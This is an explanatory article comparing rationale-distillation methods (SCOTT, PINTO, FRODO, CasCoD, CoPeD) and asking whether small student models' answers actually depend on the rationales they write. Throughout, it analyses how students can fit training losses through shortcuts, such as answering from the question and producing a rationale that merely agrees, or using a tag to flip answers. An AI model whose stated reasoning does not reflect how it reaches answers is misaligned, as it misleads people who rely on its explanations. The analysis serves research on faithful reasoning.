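Experiments from 2024 suggest that students answering multiple-choice questions may not need coherent rationales at all. Wadhwa and colleagues also showed their teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, the correct answer. As well as moving and shuffling the rationales, they masked words and tried keeping only a few. These are the results for Phi-1.5, one of their three students, on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions with four options each:

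| Training text | Rationale before answer | Rationale after answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full rationale | 63.5% | 72.5% |
| Same words, shuffled | 38.8% | 69.5% |
| 15 most influential words | not tested | 71.5% |
| The same 15 words, shuffled | not tested | 71.3% |
| 15 words similar in meaning to the answer | not tested | 56.2% |

Without any rationale, the student scored 56.8%. The researchers chose the influential words by estimating how much each one affected the answer of a GPT-2 model trained to write its rationale before answering. In any order, these words worked almost as well as full sentences. Words that only resembled the answer did not help, so the useful words seem to be those that connect the question to the answer, such as "strength" and "throw" in a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder would pitch a baseball faster.

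Masking words in the rationale gave similar results. When the rationale came after the answer, the student still benefited from it until more than about 60% of the words were masked. When the rationale came first, accuracy fell quickly once 40% were masked, and at 60% it was lower than with no rationale.

Students trained to write a heavily masked rationale before the answer often produced long runs of mask symbols and reached the length limit, so their low accuracy is poor evidence that they need a coherent argument. Even the intact rationales may have contained little reasoning toward the answer. The example that Wadhwa and colleagues print begins "The answer is B because", so a student that writes such a rationale first still states its answer before giving a reason.

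Coherence matters more when the student has to work the answer out. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 long solutions to mathematics problems. Its average score on four tests rose from 56.7% to 66.3%. Shuffling the reasoning steps eliminated the gain (56.1%). Keeping only the polished explanation at the end of each solution left the model worse than before training (49.5%).

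Yet training on solutions that reached the wrong answer still gave 63.1%, whereas rationales that were all correct led to the 16.2-point penalty. The two studies used different models, and the model in the older study had more room to improve, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But a student can at least learn how to search for an answer from a failed attempt, which it may not learn from a justification of a known answer. When Li, Cao and colleagues also removed every sentence containing words such as "wait" and "but", the score only fell to 63.0%, which is evidence against giving those words too much of the credit.

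### Agreement without derivation

Rationales written toward an answer tend to agree with it. Ma and colleagues gave a teacher randomly chosen wrong answers as if they were correct, and its reasoning reached the answer it was given 59.1% of the time on science questions and 62.5% on biology questions. About 14% would have matched by chance. This tendency is a weakness when the teacher should be solving problems, but SCOTT relies on it to get rationales for wrong answers.

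Students can also learn to write rationales that agree with their answers. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, trained four models to judge whether an image would persuade people of a message, such as "Make coffee at home". Their teachers saw the correct label and wrote rationales for it. After training, 99.1% of the students' rationales supported the answers that followed, compared with 90.3% when the same models were prompted to reason without training. GPT-5 judged whether the rationales supported the answers, and it almost always agreed with human annotators on this task. The students were about as accurate as students trained on labels alone.

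The researchers attribute the rise in consistency to the training rationales, which nearly always supported their labels. They did not train a group on label-blind rationales, which might have done as well after filtering. The consistency also did little to reveal mistakes, because when a student was wrong, its rationale still described the image accurately and supported its answer in 74% to 81% of cases, depending on the model.

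Their study also measured whether the answers depended on the evidence cited in the rationales. They edited each image to weaken that evidence and checked whether the model became less confident in its original answer. After training, consistency was higher but sensitivity to the evidence was lower. Confidence dropped 75.1% of the time before training and 65.7% after, with the rate falling in three of the four models.

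Stating the answer early could well make a student's rationale and answer more consistent while making the answer less reliable, though the mathematics experiment did not measure consistency. Suppose a student is asked how many divisors 100 has, and it starts with 12, generates a rationale for 12 and concludes with 12. The rationale and answer agree, but the answer is wrong because 100 has nine divisors.

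## Training the student on rationales that lead to different answers

Wang and colleagues add a second training item for every question to keep the student from answering from the question alone. In that item, the rationale argues for a wrong answer, and the student has to give that answer.

### Building a counterfactual item

The researchers choose a wrong answer as they do for contrastive decoding, using either the opposite answer or a random wrong option. The teacher then generates a rationale for that answer with the same decoding rule.

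The released code, *consistent CoT distillation*, swaps the two answers for this step. For the strawberry question, the main prompt now contains "yes" and the contrasting prompt contains "no". With the same invented probabilities as before, the score of "bending" falls from 0.12 to −5.93, and "walking" now has the highest score, −1.34. The swap shifts the teacher towards reasons why someone with a bad back might enjoy the work.

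Wang and colleagues illustrate the two items with the question "Do black-tailed jackrabbits fear the European wildcat?" The correct answer is no, because the two animals live on different continents. This table gives shortened versions of the rationales.

| | Factual item | Counterfactual item |
|---|---|---|
| Tag before the question | [Factual] | [Counterfactual] |
| Rationale | The wildcat does not prey on the jackrabbit, so the jackrabbit does not fear it. | The wildcat preys on the jackrabbit, so it is a threat to the jackrabbit. |
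| Answer | no | yes |
| Text that counts towards the loss | Rationale and answer | Answer only |

The factual item uses the ordinary loss. For the counterfactual item, write $r'$ for the rationale and $a'$ for the wrong answer it supports. The researchers place $r'$ in the student's output by teacher forcing and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{counterfactual}} = -\sum_{t_i \in a'} \log P(t_i \mid q, r', t_{<i}) = -\log P(a' \mid q, r').$$

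The ordinary loss also has a term for the rationale, $-\log P(r \mid q)$. Keeping that term here would train the student to write the false rationale that wildcats hunt jackrabbits. Without it, the student learns which answer goes with that rationale but is not trained to generate it. The student still conditions on the rationale when it predicts the answer, because the rationale comes just before the answer in its output.

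The tags mark which kind of item the student is working on, and they appear at the start of both the input and the output. Wang and colleagues say they added the tags to avoid confusing the student about the task.

The full training loss is the sum of the factual and counterfactual losses. The code differs slightly from this formula, averaging each loss over the tokens it covers and weighting each average by one half. If the output of a factual item has 40 tokens, a one-token answer makes up a fortieth of the factual average. The counterfactual average covers only the answer and an end-of-text marker, so a one-token answer makes up half of it. The wrong answer therefore weighs about 20 times as much as the right one.

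### Why two answers should defeat the shortcut

Suppose the items had no tags, and a student read only the question. It couldn't tell the two items apart, so it would give the correct answer the same probability $p$ both times. On a yes/no question, its average loss over the two answers would be

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln p + \ln(1-p)\big] \;\geq\; \ln 2 \approx 0.69,$$

with the minimum at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The student can't get below 0.69 however much it knows about jackrabbits, because whatever it gains on one item it loses on the other. A student that reads the rationale can bring the loss on both answers to zero, as long as each rationale clearly supports its answer. Training should therefore favour the student that reads.

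Wang and colleagues make this argument without the bound, writing that asking the student for different answers to the same question should help remove the shortcut. *PINTO* (2022) had already trained a model to be less confident when its rationale was masked or replaced, and *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) later adopted a counterfactual loss for the same reason as SCOTT.

### What the tags give away

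SCOTT's students do receive tags, and the bound doesn't apply to them. Wang and colleagues don't discuss what a student could do with the tags alone, so the calculations that follow are not theirs.

On a yes/no question, a student that knows the correct answer can fit both training items perfectly without using the rationale, by giving that answer under [Factual] and the opposite under [Counterfactual].

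More options make this harder. With $k$ options, the tag [Counterfactual] rules out the correct answer, but any of the other $k-1$ could be the one the teacher argued for. The researchers drew it at random, so the question offers no clue either. The student can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the wrong options, which leaves a loss of $\ln(k-1)$ on the counterfactual item. That is 1.39 for the five options of CommonsenseQA and 1.95 for the eight of QASC. This table shows the lowest average loss over the two answers, for a student that knows which answer is correct:

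| What the student uses | 2 options | 5 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.67 |
| Question and tag | 0 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Rationale | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tag lowers the student's loss by $\ln 2$ regardless of the number of options (the small discrepancy in the last column comes from rounding). For yes/no questions, this reduction equals the entire penalty for ignoring the rationale.

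This makes the tags a slightly odd choice, because the conflict between the two answers should push the student to read the rationale, and the tags remove part of that conflict. But leaving them out could seriously harm the student's accuracy if it still answered from the question alone. Under the code's weighting, such a student would minimise its loss by giving the correct answer a probability of about 5%, and it might then do the same on real questions.

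Flipping the answer also works less well if the student doesn't know the answer. Take a student that is right on 60% of yes/no questions and equally unsure about all of them. Using the tag would still leave it with an average loss of 0.67, barely below $\ln 2$. At 80% accuracy, the loss would be 0.50. SCOTT's students scored about 61% on StrategyQA and about 80% on CREAK, so using the rationale could still reduce their loss a lot on new questions from either dataset.

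The student sees the training questions repeatedly, so it can memorise their answers. It could even memorise the wrong option used for each multiple-choice question, because the code draws that option once and stores it. The code guards against heavy memorisation by ending training soon after the loss on held-out factual items stops improving.

Weak rationales make the student more likely to use the tag as a shortcut. Annotators judged that only 63% of the teacher's best StrategyQA rationales supported the correct answer. Rationales for wrong answers are probably harder to write well, but Wang and colleagues report no such ratings for them. If the rationale for "yes" leaves the question open, the tag is the student's best clue to the answer, and training on that example reinforces using the tag.

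A bigger problem remains even with many options and good rationales. The student could learn to answer from the rationale under [Counterfactual] but from the question under [Factual]. This would fit every training item, because under [Factual] the question and the rationale always lead to the same answer. *Consistent CoT distillation* uses [Factual], the tag for ordinary use, before every test question and in the tests that edit a student's rationale to see whether the answer changes.

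So the loss can't guarantee that the student's ordinary answers depend on its rationales. Reliance on the rationale may still carry over from one tag to the other, because the student uses the same parameters under both and one way of answering could be easier to learn than two. Only experiments can show how much carries over, and the tests use [Factual] so that they measure the student's ordinary answers.

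### Copying the conclusion

A student that always reads the rationale may still need very little of it. The factual rationale about the wildcat ends by concluding that the jackrabbit does not fear it, and the student can turn that clause into "no" without reasoning about predators. A student that did only this would fit both items, with or without tags. Its answers would depend on the rationale only through the last clause, so changing the premises alone would not affect them.

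The teacher's rationales make it easy for the student to copy the answer. Most of the ten contrastive decoding samples that Wang and colleagues print end with a sentence that begins with "Thus" and restates the answer. On multiple-choice questions, a student could look for the option that the rationale mentions. In six of the seven worked examples in the teacher's CommonsenseQA prompt, the rationale contains the words of the correct option. In one, the question is which home entertainment equipment needs cable, and the rationale for "television" begins with the statement that cable can be fixed to a television.

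Even with the counterfactual loss, the student can still take the rationale's conclusion from the question instead of deriving it from the premises. This loss covers only the answer, so it never trains the student to get from "the wildcat preys on the jackrabbit" to "the jackrabbit fears the wildcat". In ordinary use the student has to write that conclusion itself, and the shortcut would then affect the rationale instead of the answer directly. The factual items do train the student to write conclusions, but in those items the question and the premises lead to the same conclusion, so the student can use either.

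A possible remedy is to remove the conclusion from the counterfactual rationale, so that the student has to infer "yes" from the claim that wildcats hunt jackrabbits. This would work only if the premises were strong enough to determine the answer, and many of GPT-NeoX's were not.

*VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, 2026) uses the same kind of training in a case where the answer is supposed to depend on one statement. It trains an audio model with 2.85 billion parameters to detect synthetic speech. Before deciding, the model fills in a set of fields, one of which lists the synthetic stretches of the recording. The training text comes from labels and acoustic measurements, not from a teacher model. Xiao and Dang noticed the familiar problem that the model could decide from the audio and write a rationale to match. In 20% of the rationale examples, they therefore reversed the field for synthetic stretches,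 replacing a stretch with "none" or "none" with a stretch, and trained the model only on the decision that followed.

They don't mention a tag on the reversed examples when they describe the method. Without a tag, a model that relied on the sound alone would have an average loss of at least 0.50 if one example in five were reversed, by the same reasoning as for the untagged yes/no pairs.

To test the result, Xiao and Dang reversed the field using wording the model had not seen in training. The model's decision followed the edit in 99.5% of cases, compared with 73.8% for a model trained without reversed examples. The decision never changed when they contradicted fields that describe features such as background noise or loudness. They kept the audio the same while changing the text, so this is good evidence that the decision depends on the text.

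But the model only had to learn a very simple rule, that a recording is fake if the field lists a synthetic stretch and genuine if it doesn't. Xiao and Dang designed it that way, and they can check whether the field is true for test recordings with labelled stretches. In SCOTT, the nearest equivalent to the field is the concluding clause. If a student answers "no" only because it has just written that the jackrabbit does not fear the wildcat, a reader still doesn't know what led the student to write that clause.

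### How SCOTT's students scored

Wang and colleagues trained T5 students with three billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA, CREAK and QASC, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The results date from 2023 and used small models that are now old.

They trained students on rationales from greedy decoding and from both versions of contrastive decoding, each with and without the counterfactual loss. For comparison, they trained a student on rationales written by people, but could not use the counterfactual loss because nobody had written rationales for wrong answers. They also prompted the teacher, GPT-NeoX, to reason and then answer, without training it further.

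Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness with a simulator, a T5 model with 770 million parameters trained to predict the student's answer. The score is the simulator's accuracy given the question and the student's rationale, minus its accuracy given only the question. They call this score LAS, but their formula doesn't adjust for leakage, so "simulatability gain" is a more accurate name. The arrows in the next table show how the gain (in percentage points) changed when they added the counterfactual loss.

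| Source of the rationales | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | CREAK | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX, prompted only | 11.7 | 1.1 | 7.6 | 32.0 |
| People | 8.7 | 3.4 | 14.0 | 43.8 |
| Greedy decoding | 10.6 → 15.2 | 19.4 → 25.6 | 16.2 → 16.0 | 41.4 → 39.9 |
| Contrast with a blank answer | 13.2 → 17.7 | 22.4 → 28.5 | 17.3 → 18.4 | 42.6 → 46.6 |
| Contrast with a wrong answer | 16.0 → 17.9 | 20.8 → 29.4 | 17.5 → 21.9 | 42.7 → 45.3 |

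The counterfactual loss raised the gain in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Both exceptions involve greedy decoding, which suggests that the loss needs rationales that actually argue for the wrong answer. Even without the counterfactual loss, students trained on rationales the teacher produced with contrastive decoding had higher gains than students trained on greedy ones on all four datasets, though the difference was little more than a point on CREAK and QASC.

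The gains from the counterfactual loss don't follow the tag calculation in any simple way. If students had mostly learned to flip the answer, the loss should have helped least on StrategyQA and CREAK, which have two options, and most on QASC, which has eight. Averaged over the three decoding methods, it added 7.0 points on StrategyQA, 3.7 on CommonsenseQA, 1.8 on CREAK and 1.7 on QASC. StrategyQA may have gained most because the students knew so few of the answers that flipping was little use to them. That doesn't explain the small gain on QASC, where they scored only about 64%. The datasets differ in too many other ways for these four averages to show whether students mostly learned to flip the answer.

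The students wrote these rationales under the [Factual] tag, so training on the counterfactual items did have some effect beyond those items. But the increase was only in consistency between rationale and answer. A student that took its answer from the question and then wrote a matching rationale would also score well, because the simulator-based score only requires the two to agree. Wang and colleagues also tested students with edited rationales under the same tag, and those tests are better evidence that the answers depend on the rationales.

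Accuracy (in per cent) hardly moved:

| Source of the rationales | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | CREAK | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX, prompted only | 38.4 | 55.3 | 67.7 | 32.6 |
| People | 75.7 | 63.6 | 81.4 | 68.6 |
| Greedy decoding | 75.2 → 75.0 | 61.5 → 60.7 | 79.9 → 79.7 | 65.0 → 63.7 |
| Contrast with a blank answer | 74.9 → 74.9 | 61.4 → 61.5 | 79.5 → 79.3 | 62.1 → 63.0 |
| Contrast with a wrong answer | 75.3 → 75.4 | 60.6 → 60.8 | 80.2 → 78.5 | 64.0 → 63.5 |

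The counterfactual loss lowered scores by 0.3 points on average, and the largest change was a drop of 1.7 points on CREAK. The students scored much higher than their teacher, GPT-NeoX, but they had been trained on thousands of correct answers, while GPT-NeoX had only a handful of examples in its prompt.

The student trained on human rationales was the most accurate on every dataset. Wang and colleagues argue that this accuracy is suspect because human rationales support their answers less consistently, so the student learns to treat the rationale and the answer as separate tasks and to exploit patterns in the question. This explanation fits CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, where that student's simulatability gains were very low, but it fits QASC poorly. On QASC, the student had a higher gain than any other student trained without the counterfactual loss, and it was 5.1 points more accurate than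 the student trained with the full SCOTT method. The human rationales may simply have contained better facts than GPT-NeoX's.

Hendriks, Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Language Model*, found that a variant of counterfactual training gave much lower accuracy than the separate-task design that Hsieh and colleagues introduced. They trained T5 students on CommonsenseQA with explanations from LLaMA-2-13B. With counterfactual training, the 220-million-parameter student scored 12.66 points lower and the 770-million-parameter student 6.24 points lower. Adding the counterfactual items to the separate-task training lowered the smaller student's accuracy by 4.73 points and made no significant difference to the larger student's.

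They suggest that training on wrong answers confused the students. Their comparison can't show this clearly because, unlike Wang and colleagues, they didn't train a student to answer and explain together without counterfactual items. Their variant also has a version of the tag problem. The students received a ready-made explanation only when it was wrong, so its presence alone signaled that they should avoid the correct answer.

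Hendriks and colleagues also asked 117 people to rate the students' explanations on a five-point scale for qualities such as plausibility and completeness. Explanations from counterfactual training averaged about 4.0, and those from separate-task training scored 0.14 higher. This result may be compatible with SCOTT, although Hendriks and colleagues see a conflict. Wang and colleagues measured how well a rationale predicts the answer, and a rationale can do that without reading any better.

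Wang and colleagues also trained students with 220 million and 770 million parameters. Larger students had higher accuracy but lower simulatability gain. Wang and colleagues think this is because larger students are better at answering without the rationale. That would fit the tag calculation, since a student that knows more answers loses less by flipping them. If the trend continued in today's much larger students, it would be harder to make them follow their rationales with the counterfactual loss. But some of the drop in simulatability gain may come from the simulator. When a student gets more questions right, a simulator that has learned the task can predict more of its answers from the question alone, so the rationale improves those predictions less.

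## Other training objectives that tie answers to rationales

SCOTT's counterfactual loss trains a student to give a wrong answer if the rationale supports it. FRODO, the method in *Making Reasoning Matter*, does the same. *PINTO* instead trains a model to be less confident when its rationale is damaged. CoPeD trains the student to rewrite bad rationales (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*). CasCoD uses no bad rationales in training (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation*).

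Even if the rationale for the strawberry question is that strawberries grow at shoulder height and picking them is therefore easy on the back, the correct answer is still no.

| Method | Text the student sees in training | What it learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| SCOTT, FRODO | The shoulder-height argument | "Yes" |
| PINTO | A rationale with all its words hidden or some replaced at random | "No", with less confidence |
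| CoPeD | The shoulder-height argument, marked as wrong | A correct rationale, such as one about bending |
| CasCoD | Only rationales that reach "no" | No target for a bad rationale |

If a student's answer depends on its rationale, someone can correct the rationale and see the answer change, but every serious mistake in the student's reasoning also becomes a mistake in its answer. Training the student to resist bad reasoning protects it from those mistakes, but a student that ignores all rationales would be protected too. A training target can therefore favour dependence on the rationale or robustness to bad reasoning, and it may be hard to get both.

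### PINTO: lower confidence when the rationale is damaged

PINTO has the same lead author as SCOTT and also uses GPT-NeoX to write rationales. In PINTO, however, the frozen GPT-NeoX writes them at test time too, so no student learns to write them. A T5 model with 220 million parameters chooses the answer.

Without being given the correct answer, GPT-NeoX writes one rationale for each option, such as one for "yes" and one for "no" on the strawberry question. If it wrote only one rationale, it would often have already chosen the answer, and the T5 model would just copy it. The researchers assume that GPT-NeoX will produce accurate supporting facts only for the correct option. The T5 model takes each rationale as input, along with the question and options, and scores the matching option by the average log probability of that option's tokens. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities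 across the options.

Write $A$ for the set of options, $R$ for their rationales and $a^*$ for the correct answer. The ordinary part of the loss is $-\log P(a^* \mid q, A, R)$. The other part uses damaged rationales $R'$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = -\sum_{a \in A} Q'(a) \log P(a \mid q, A, R'), \qquad Q'(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[a = a^*] + \frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}.$$

For each training batch, the researchers randomly either hide the rationales from the T5 model's attention or replace 30% of the rationale tokens with random ones. The target $Q'$ moves some probability from the correct answer to the others, a technique called label smoothing.

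With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a value chosen only for illustration, and five answer options, the target is 0.84 for the correct answer and 0.04 for each of the others. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly has a loss of 0.97, while one that matches the target has the lowest possible loss, 0.66.

The correct answer keeps the highest target probability for any $\varepsilon$ below 1. A model that meets the target perfectly therefore gives the same answer with or without its rationales, and only its confidence changes. The items with hidden rationales also train it to answer from the question alone. It could also learn to lower its confidence whenever a rationale is missing or garbled, without using the content of intact rationales.

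The next table gives accuracy (in per cent) and then the faithfulness score, LAS, which the researchers measured with a T5 simulator of 220 million parameters.

| Training of the 220-million-parameter T5 | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 58.7 / – | 58.1 / – | 55.9 / – | 35.6 / – |
| Distilled to write the rationale, then answer | 52.0 / 11.3 | 50.2 / 1.3 | 48.9 / 13.8 | 33.3 / 31.8 |
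| PINTO without the damaged-rationale loss | 59.5 / 18.8 | 57.1 / 1.5 | 56.7 / 17.0 | 37.5 / 37.9 |
| PINTO | 61.7 / 24.2 | 60.9 / 3.4 | 58.9 / 18.0 | 37.8 / 39.0 |

The extra loss improved both measures on every dataset. But on three of the four, using only hidden rationales in that loss gave a lower faithfulness score than leaving the loss out. This fits the worry that such examples teach the model to answer from the question. Replacing words worked better than hiding them, and mixing the two worked best. PINTO also had the highest accuracy in all five tests where a model trained on one dataset answered questions from another.

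To test how much the T5 model depended on the rationales, the researchers gave it ones that GPT-NeoX had written for unrelated questions with the same answer options. PINTO's accuracy fell by 2.62 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.55 on OpenBookQA. Without the extra loss, it fell by 0.88 and 0.35. The loss therefore increased the effect of the rationales, but the model was still almost as accurate with irrelevant ones. The drop in accuracy may understate how many answers changed, since changes from wrong to right would offset changes from right to wrong.

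### FRODO: write good rationales, but follow bad ones

FRODO uses two small models, one to write the rationale and the other to answer. For training, the researchers used correct rationales from GPT-3, along with counterfactual rationales and rationales made up of irrelevant facts.

The writer first trains on correct rationales in the ordinary way. It then goes through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred text more probable relative to a rejected one. With $r$ for the correct rationale and $r'$ for a counterfactual or irrelevant one, the loss is

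$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(r \mid q)}{\pi_0(r \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(r' \mid q)}{\pi_0(r' \mid q)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the writer during this training, $\pi_0$ is the writer before it, and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.25. The loss starts at 0.69 and would drop to 0.53 if the correct rationale's probability doubled and the counterfactual rationale's probability halved. FRODO trains the writer against counterfactual rationales, whereas SCOTT only avoids training its student to write them.

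The answering model has three losses. The ordinary loss, $-\log P(a^* \mid q, r)$, trains the model to give the correct answer after the correct rationale. The counterfactual loss, $-\log P(a' \mid q, r')$, trains it to give the wrong answer after the rationale that supports that answer, as in SCOTT. Neither formula includes a tag to distinguish the two cases, so a model that used only the question couldn't fit both answers.

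The third loss compares the correct answer's raw score, or logit, under the two rationales. If $h(r)$ is that score with rationale $r$, the difference is $\Delta = h(r) - h(r')$. *Making Reasoning Matter* prints the loss as $\max(0, \Delta + 1)$, which appears to have the wrong sign. Minimising it would push $\Delta$ down to −1, so that the correct answer scored *higher* after the counterfactual rationale. The standard margin loss is

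$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max(0,\, 1 - \Delta).$$

The standard loss reaches zero once the correct answer scores at least 1 higher with the correct rationale than with the counterfactual one. If those scores are 4 and 1, $\Delta$ is 3, so the standard loss is 0, but the printed one is 4. The error is probably only in the printed formula, because removing this loss made the model's answers less dependent on the rationale, and removing a loss with the printed sign should have made them more dependent on it.

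These are the accuracies (in per cent) with two T5 models of 770 million parameters each:

| Training | StrategyQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on rationales | 63.6 | 77.7 | 65.5 | 59.4 |
| FRODO | 68.4 | 83.4 | 70.2 | 64.2 |
| FRODO without DPO | 66.2 | 82.2 | 68.1 | 62.4 |
| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 65.2 | 82.1 | 66.4 | 60.1 |
| FRODO without the margin loss | 65.5 | 81.3 | 66.2 | 62.1 |

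Removing the counterfactual loss lowered scores by 3.1 points on average, but adding a similar loss in SCOTT slightly lowered accuracy. The difference may be because GPT-3 wrote more convincing counterfactual rationales than GPT-NeoX, or because the loss works better in a model that only has to answer. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers also tested how much the answers of three-billion-parameter models depend on the rationale. They supplied a GPT-4 rationale for the question, then swapped it for one that leads to a different answer. FRODO's accuracy on StrategyQA fell by 39.9 points, so at least 39.9% of its answers changed. The drop was 32.2 points after ordinary training, 34.6 for FRODO without the counterfactual loss, and 36.2 without the margin loss.

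On QuaRel, FRODO's accuracy fell by 31.2 points, only 2.0 points more than with ordinary training. Correct rationales for multiple-choice questions often contain the answer, and the researchers observed that ordinary training teaches the model to copy that answer.

*Making Reasoning Matter* calls this result an improvement in "robustness", but the model is less robust to bad reasoning, because it loses more accuracy when someone gives it a false argument. FRODO relies on its writer to produce few false arguments.

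### CasCoD: the same loss with different weights

Dai and colleagues began with the problem that training on rationales can hurt a model's performance on tasks outside its training set. They trained LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on part of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult reasoning tasks. On four other test sets, the model averaged 38.8% after training on ChatGPT's rationales and 47.4% after training on answers alone.

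They think the student picks an answer as soon as it has read the question, and that this answer then limits its reasoning. In one of their examples, the question is why someone brought a swimsuit to a ski resort. The correct option is "To swim in a heated pool", which a student could choose by matching "swimsuit" with "swim".

CasCoD trains the student in two steps. The student learns to write the rationale from the question, then to give the answer from the question and rationale together. The loss is

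$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\big[-\log P(r \mid q)\big] + \alpha\big[-\log P(a \mid q, r)\big].$$

These are the same two terms as in ordinary training, so CasCoD mainly changes their weights. The change can be large if CasCoD's code averages each term over its own tokens, as SCOTT's code does. With a 40-token rationale and a one-token answer, the answer then gets 30% of the weight in CasCoD's loss at $\alpha = 0.3$, compared with about 2% in an ordinary average over all the tokens.

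Dai and colleagues acknowledge the similarity. They also built a version that computes both terms in a single pass, and it did worse than the two-step version on every test set. They conclude that the separate steps are essential. Nothing in the formula accounts for the gap, so it may come from details such as how each version formats the text.

CasCoD keeps only rationales that lead to the correct answer, so its loss doesn't penalise the shortcut. If CasCoD makes answers more dependent on rationales, it must do so indirectly.

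Its main benefit is accuracy. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the student scored 59.4% on unseen questions from the BIG-Bench Hard tasks it had trained on, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training on rationales and 51.5% for the answer-only student. On the four other test sets it scored 47.2% and did not beat the answer-only student.

Consistency between rationale and answer hardly improved. Dai and colleagues measured it by simulatability gain, which they call LAS, using ChatGPT and GPT-4 as simulators. CasCoD averaged 36.2 points and ordinary training 35.3, and the two tied when ChatGPT was the simulator. The separate-task design from Hsieh and colleagues scored only 3.3, as one might expect when a student produces its rationale and answer in separate runs.

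Dai and colleagues also tested their theory about preset answers. They prompted each student to answer immediately, then checked whether its answer after reasoning was correct. These are the results for a set of reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench that the students had not trained on:

| Training | Correct after reasoning if the immediate answer was right | Correct after reasoning if the immediate answer was wrong | Difference |
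|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.5% | 20.3% | 27.2 points |
| CasCoD | 57.4% | 26.7% | 30.7 points |

They conclude that CasCoD reduces the harm from wrong preset answers and increases the benefit of right ones. But a more accurate student would tend to do better in both columns. If CasCoD had weakened the connection between the immediate answer and the final one, the difference between the columns should have shrunk, but it grew on all four test sets.

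### CoPeD: replace the bad rationale

Xie and colleagues used the same datasets as Dai and colleagues, again with ChatGPT as the teacher. For each question, the teacher wrote a correct rationale and an incorrect one that used similar reasoning but reached a different conclusion.

The student learns two tasks. In one, it reads the question and writes the correct rationale, the sentence "the rationale is right" and the answer. In the other, it reads the question, the erroneous rationale and the sentence "the rationale is wrong", then writes the correct rationale but no answer. In the strawberry example, the student would have to replace the claim about shoulder height with one about bending. The two tasks have equal weight.

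Neither task penalises the shortcut, because the student only practises answering after correct rationales. The student could also do the correction task by writing a new rationale without working out what was wrong with the old one.

Xie and colleagues then weight the examples in the answering task, because a rationale can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. If $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the student's loss on a rationale and $\mathcal{L}_a$ its loss on the answer, the weight of an example is proportional to

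$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mathcal{L}_r + \mathcal{L}_a + |\mathcal{L}_r - \mathcal{L}_a|}{\tau}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{2\max(\mathcal{L}_r, \mathcal{L}_a)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights differ. The right-hand side follows from simple algebra and shows that only the larger loss matters. With $\tau = 1$, an example whose larger loss is 0.5 gets 2.7 times the weight of one whose larger loss is 1.

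The weighting is meant to favour rationales that support their answers. But the answer loss is also low when the student can guess the answer from the question, whatever the rationale contains. The weighting may therefore keep some of the examples that most encourage the student to ignore the rationale, while reducing the weight of hard questions with good rationales.

Xie and colleagues tested LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B. The table gives accuracy (in per cent) on unseen questions from BIG-Bench Hard and the average accuracy over the four other test sets.

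| Training | LLaMA2, BIG-Bench Hard | LLaMA2, other tests | Mistral, BIG-Bench Hard | Mistral, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.5 | 40.7 | 72.5 | 48.9 |
| SCOTT | 43.1 | 28.7 | 31.9 | 38.2 |
| CasCoD | 60.2 | 47.3 | 70.5 | 59.4 |
| CoPeD | 69.8 | 48.7 | 75.2 | 57.7 |

With LLaMA2, the two tasks alone raised accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard from 58.5% to 63.1%, and the weighting alone raised it to 60.9%. Together they raised it to 69.8%, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. Mistral gained much less on these questions. CasCoD did better than CoPeD on the other tests.

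To measure faithfulness, Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT and GPT-4 judge whether each rationale supported the student's answer, which is a test of consistency. On average, the judges found this support in 81.2% of CoPeD's rationales, 77.4% of CasCoD's and 74.2% of those from ordinary training. They also judged whether each rationale supported the *correct* answer, and CoPeD again scored highest, at 70.2%, followed by CasCoD at 64.9% and ordinary training at 59.3%. CoPeD's students therefore seem to write better rationales, but neither measure tests whether the students use those rationales to reach their answers.

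### Why the scores can't rank the methods

The published scores come from quite different experiments:

| Method | Source of the rationales | Model that answers | Main test of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOTT | GPT-NeoX | T5, 3 billion | T5 simulator, 770 million |
| PINTO | GPT-NeoX, also at test time | T5, 220 million | T5 simulator, 220 million |
| FRODO | GPT-3 | T5, 770 million or 3 billion | Fall in accuracy after swapping the rationale |
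| CasCoD | ChatGPT | LLaMA2, 7 billion | ChatGPT and GPT-4 as simulators |
| CoPeD | ChatGPT | LLaMA2 or Mistral, 7 billion | ChatGPT and GPT-4 as judges |

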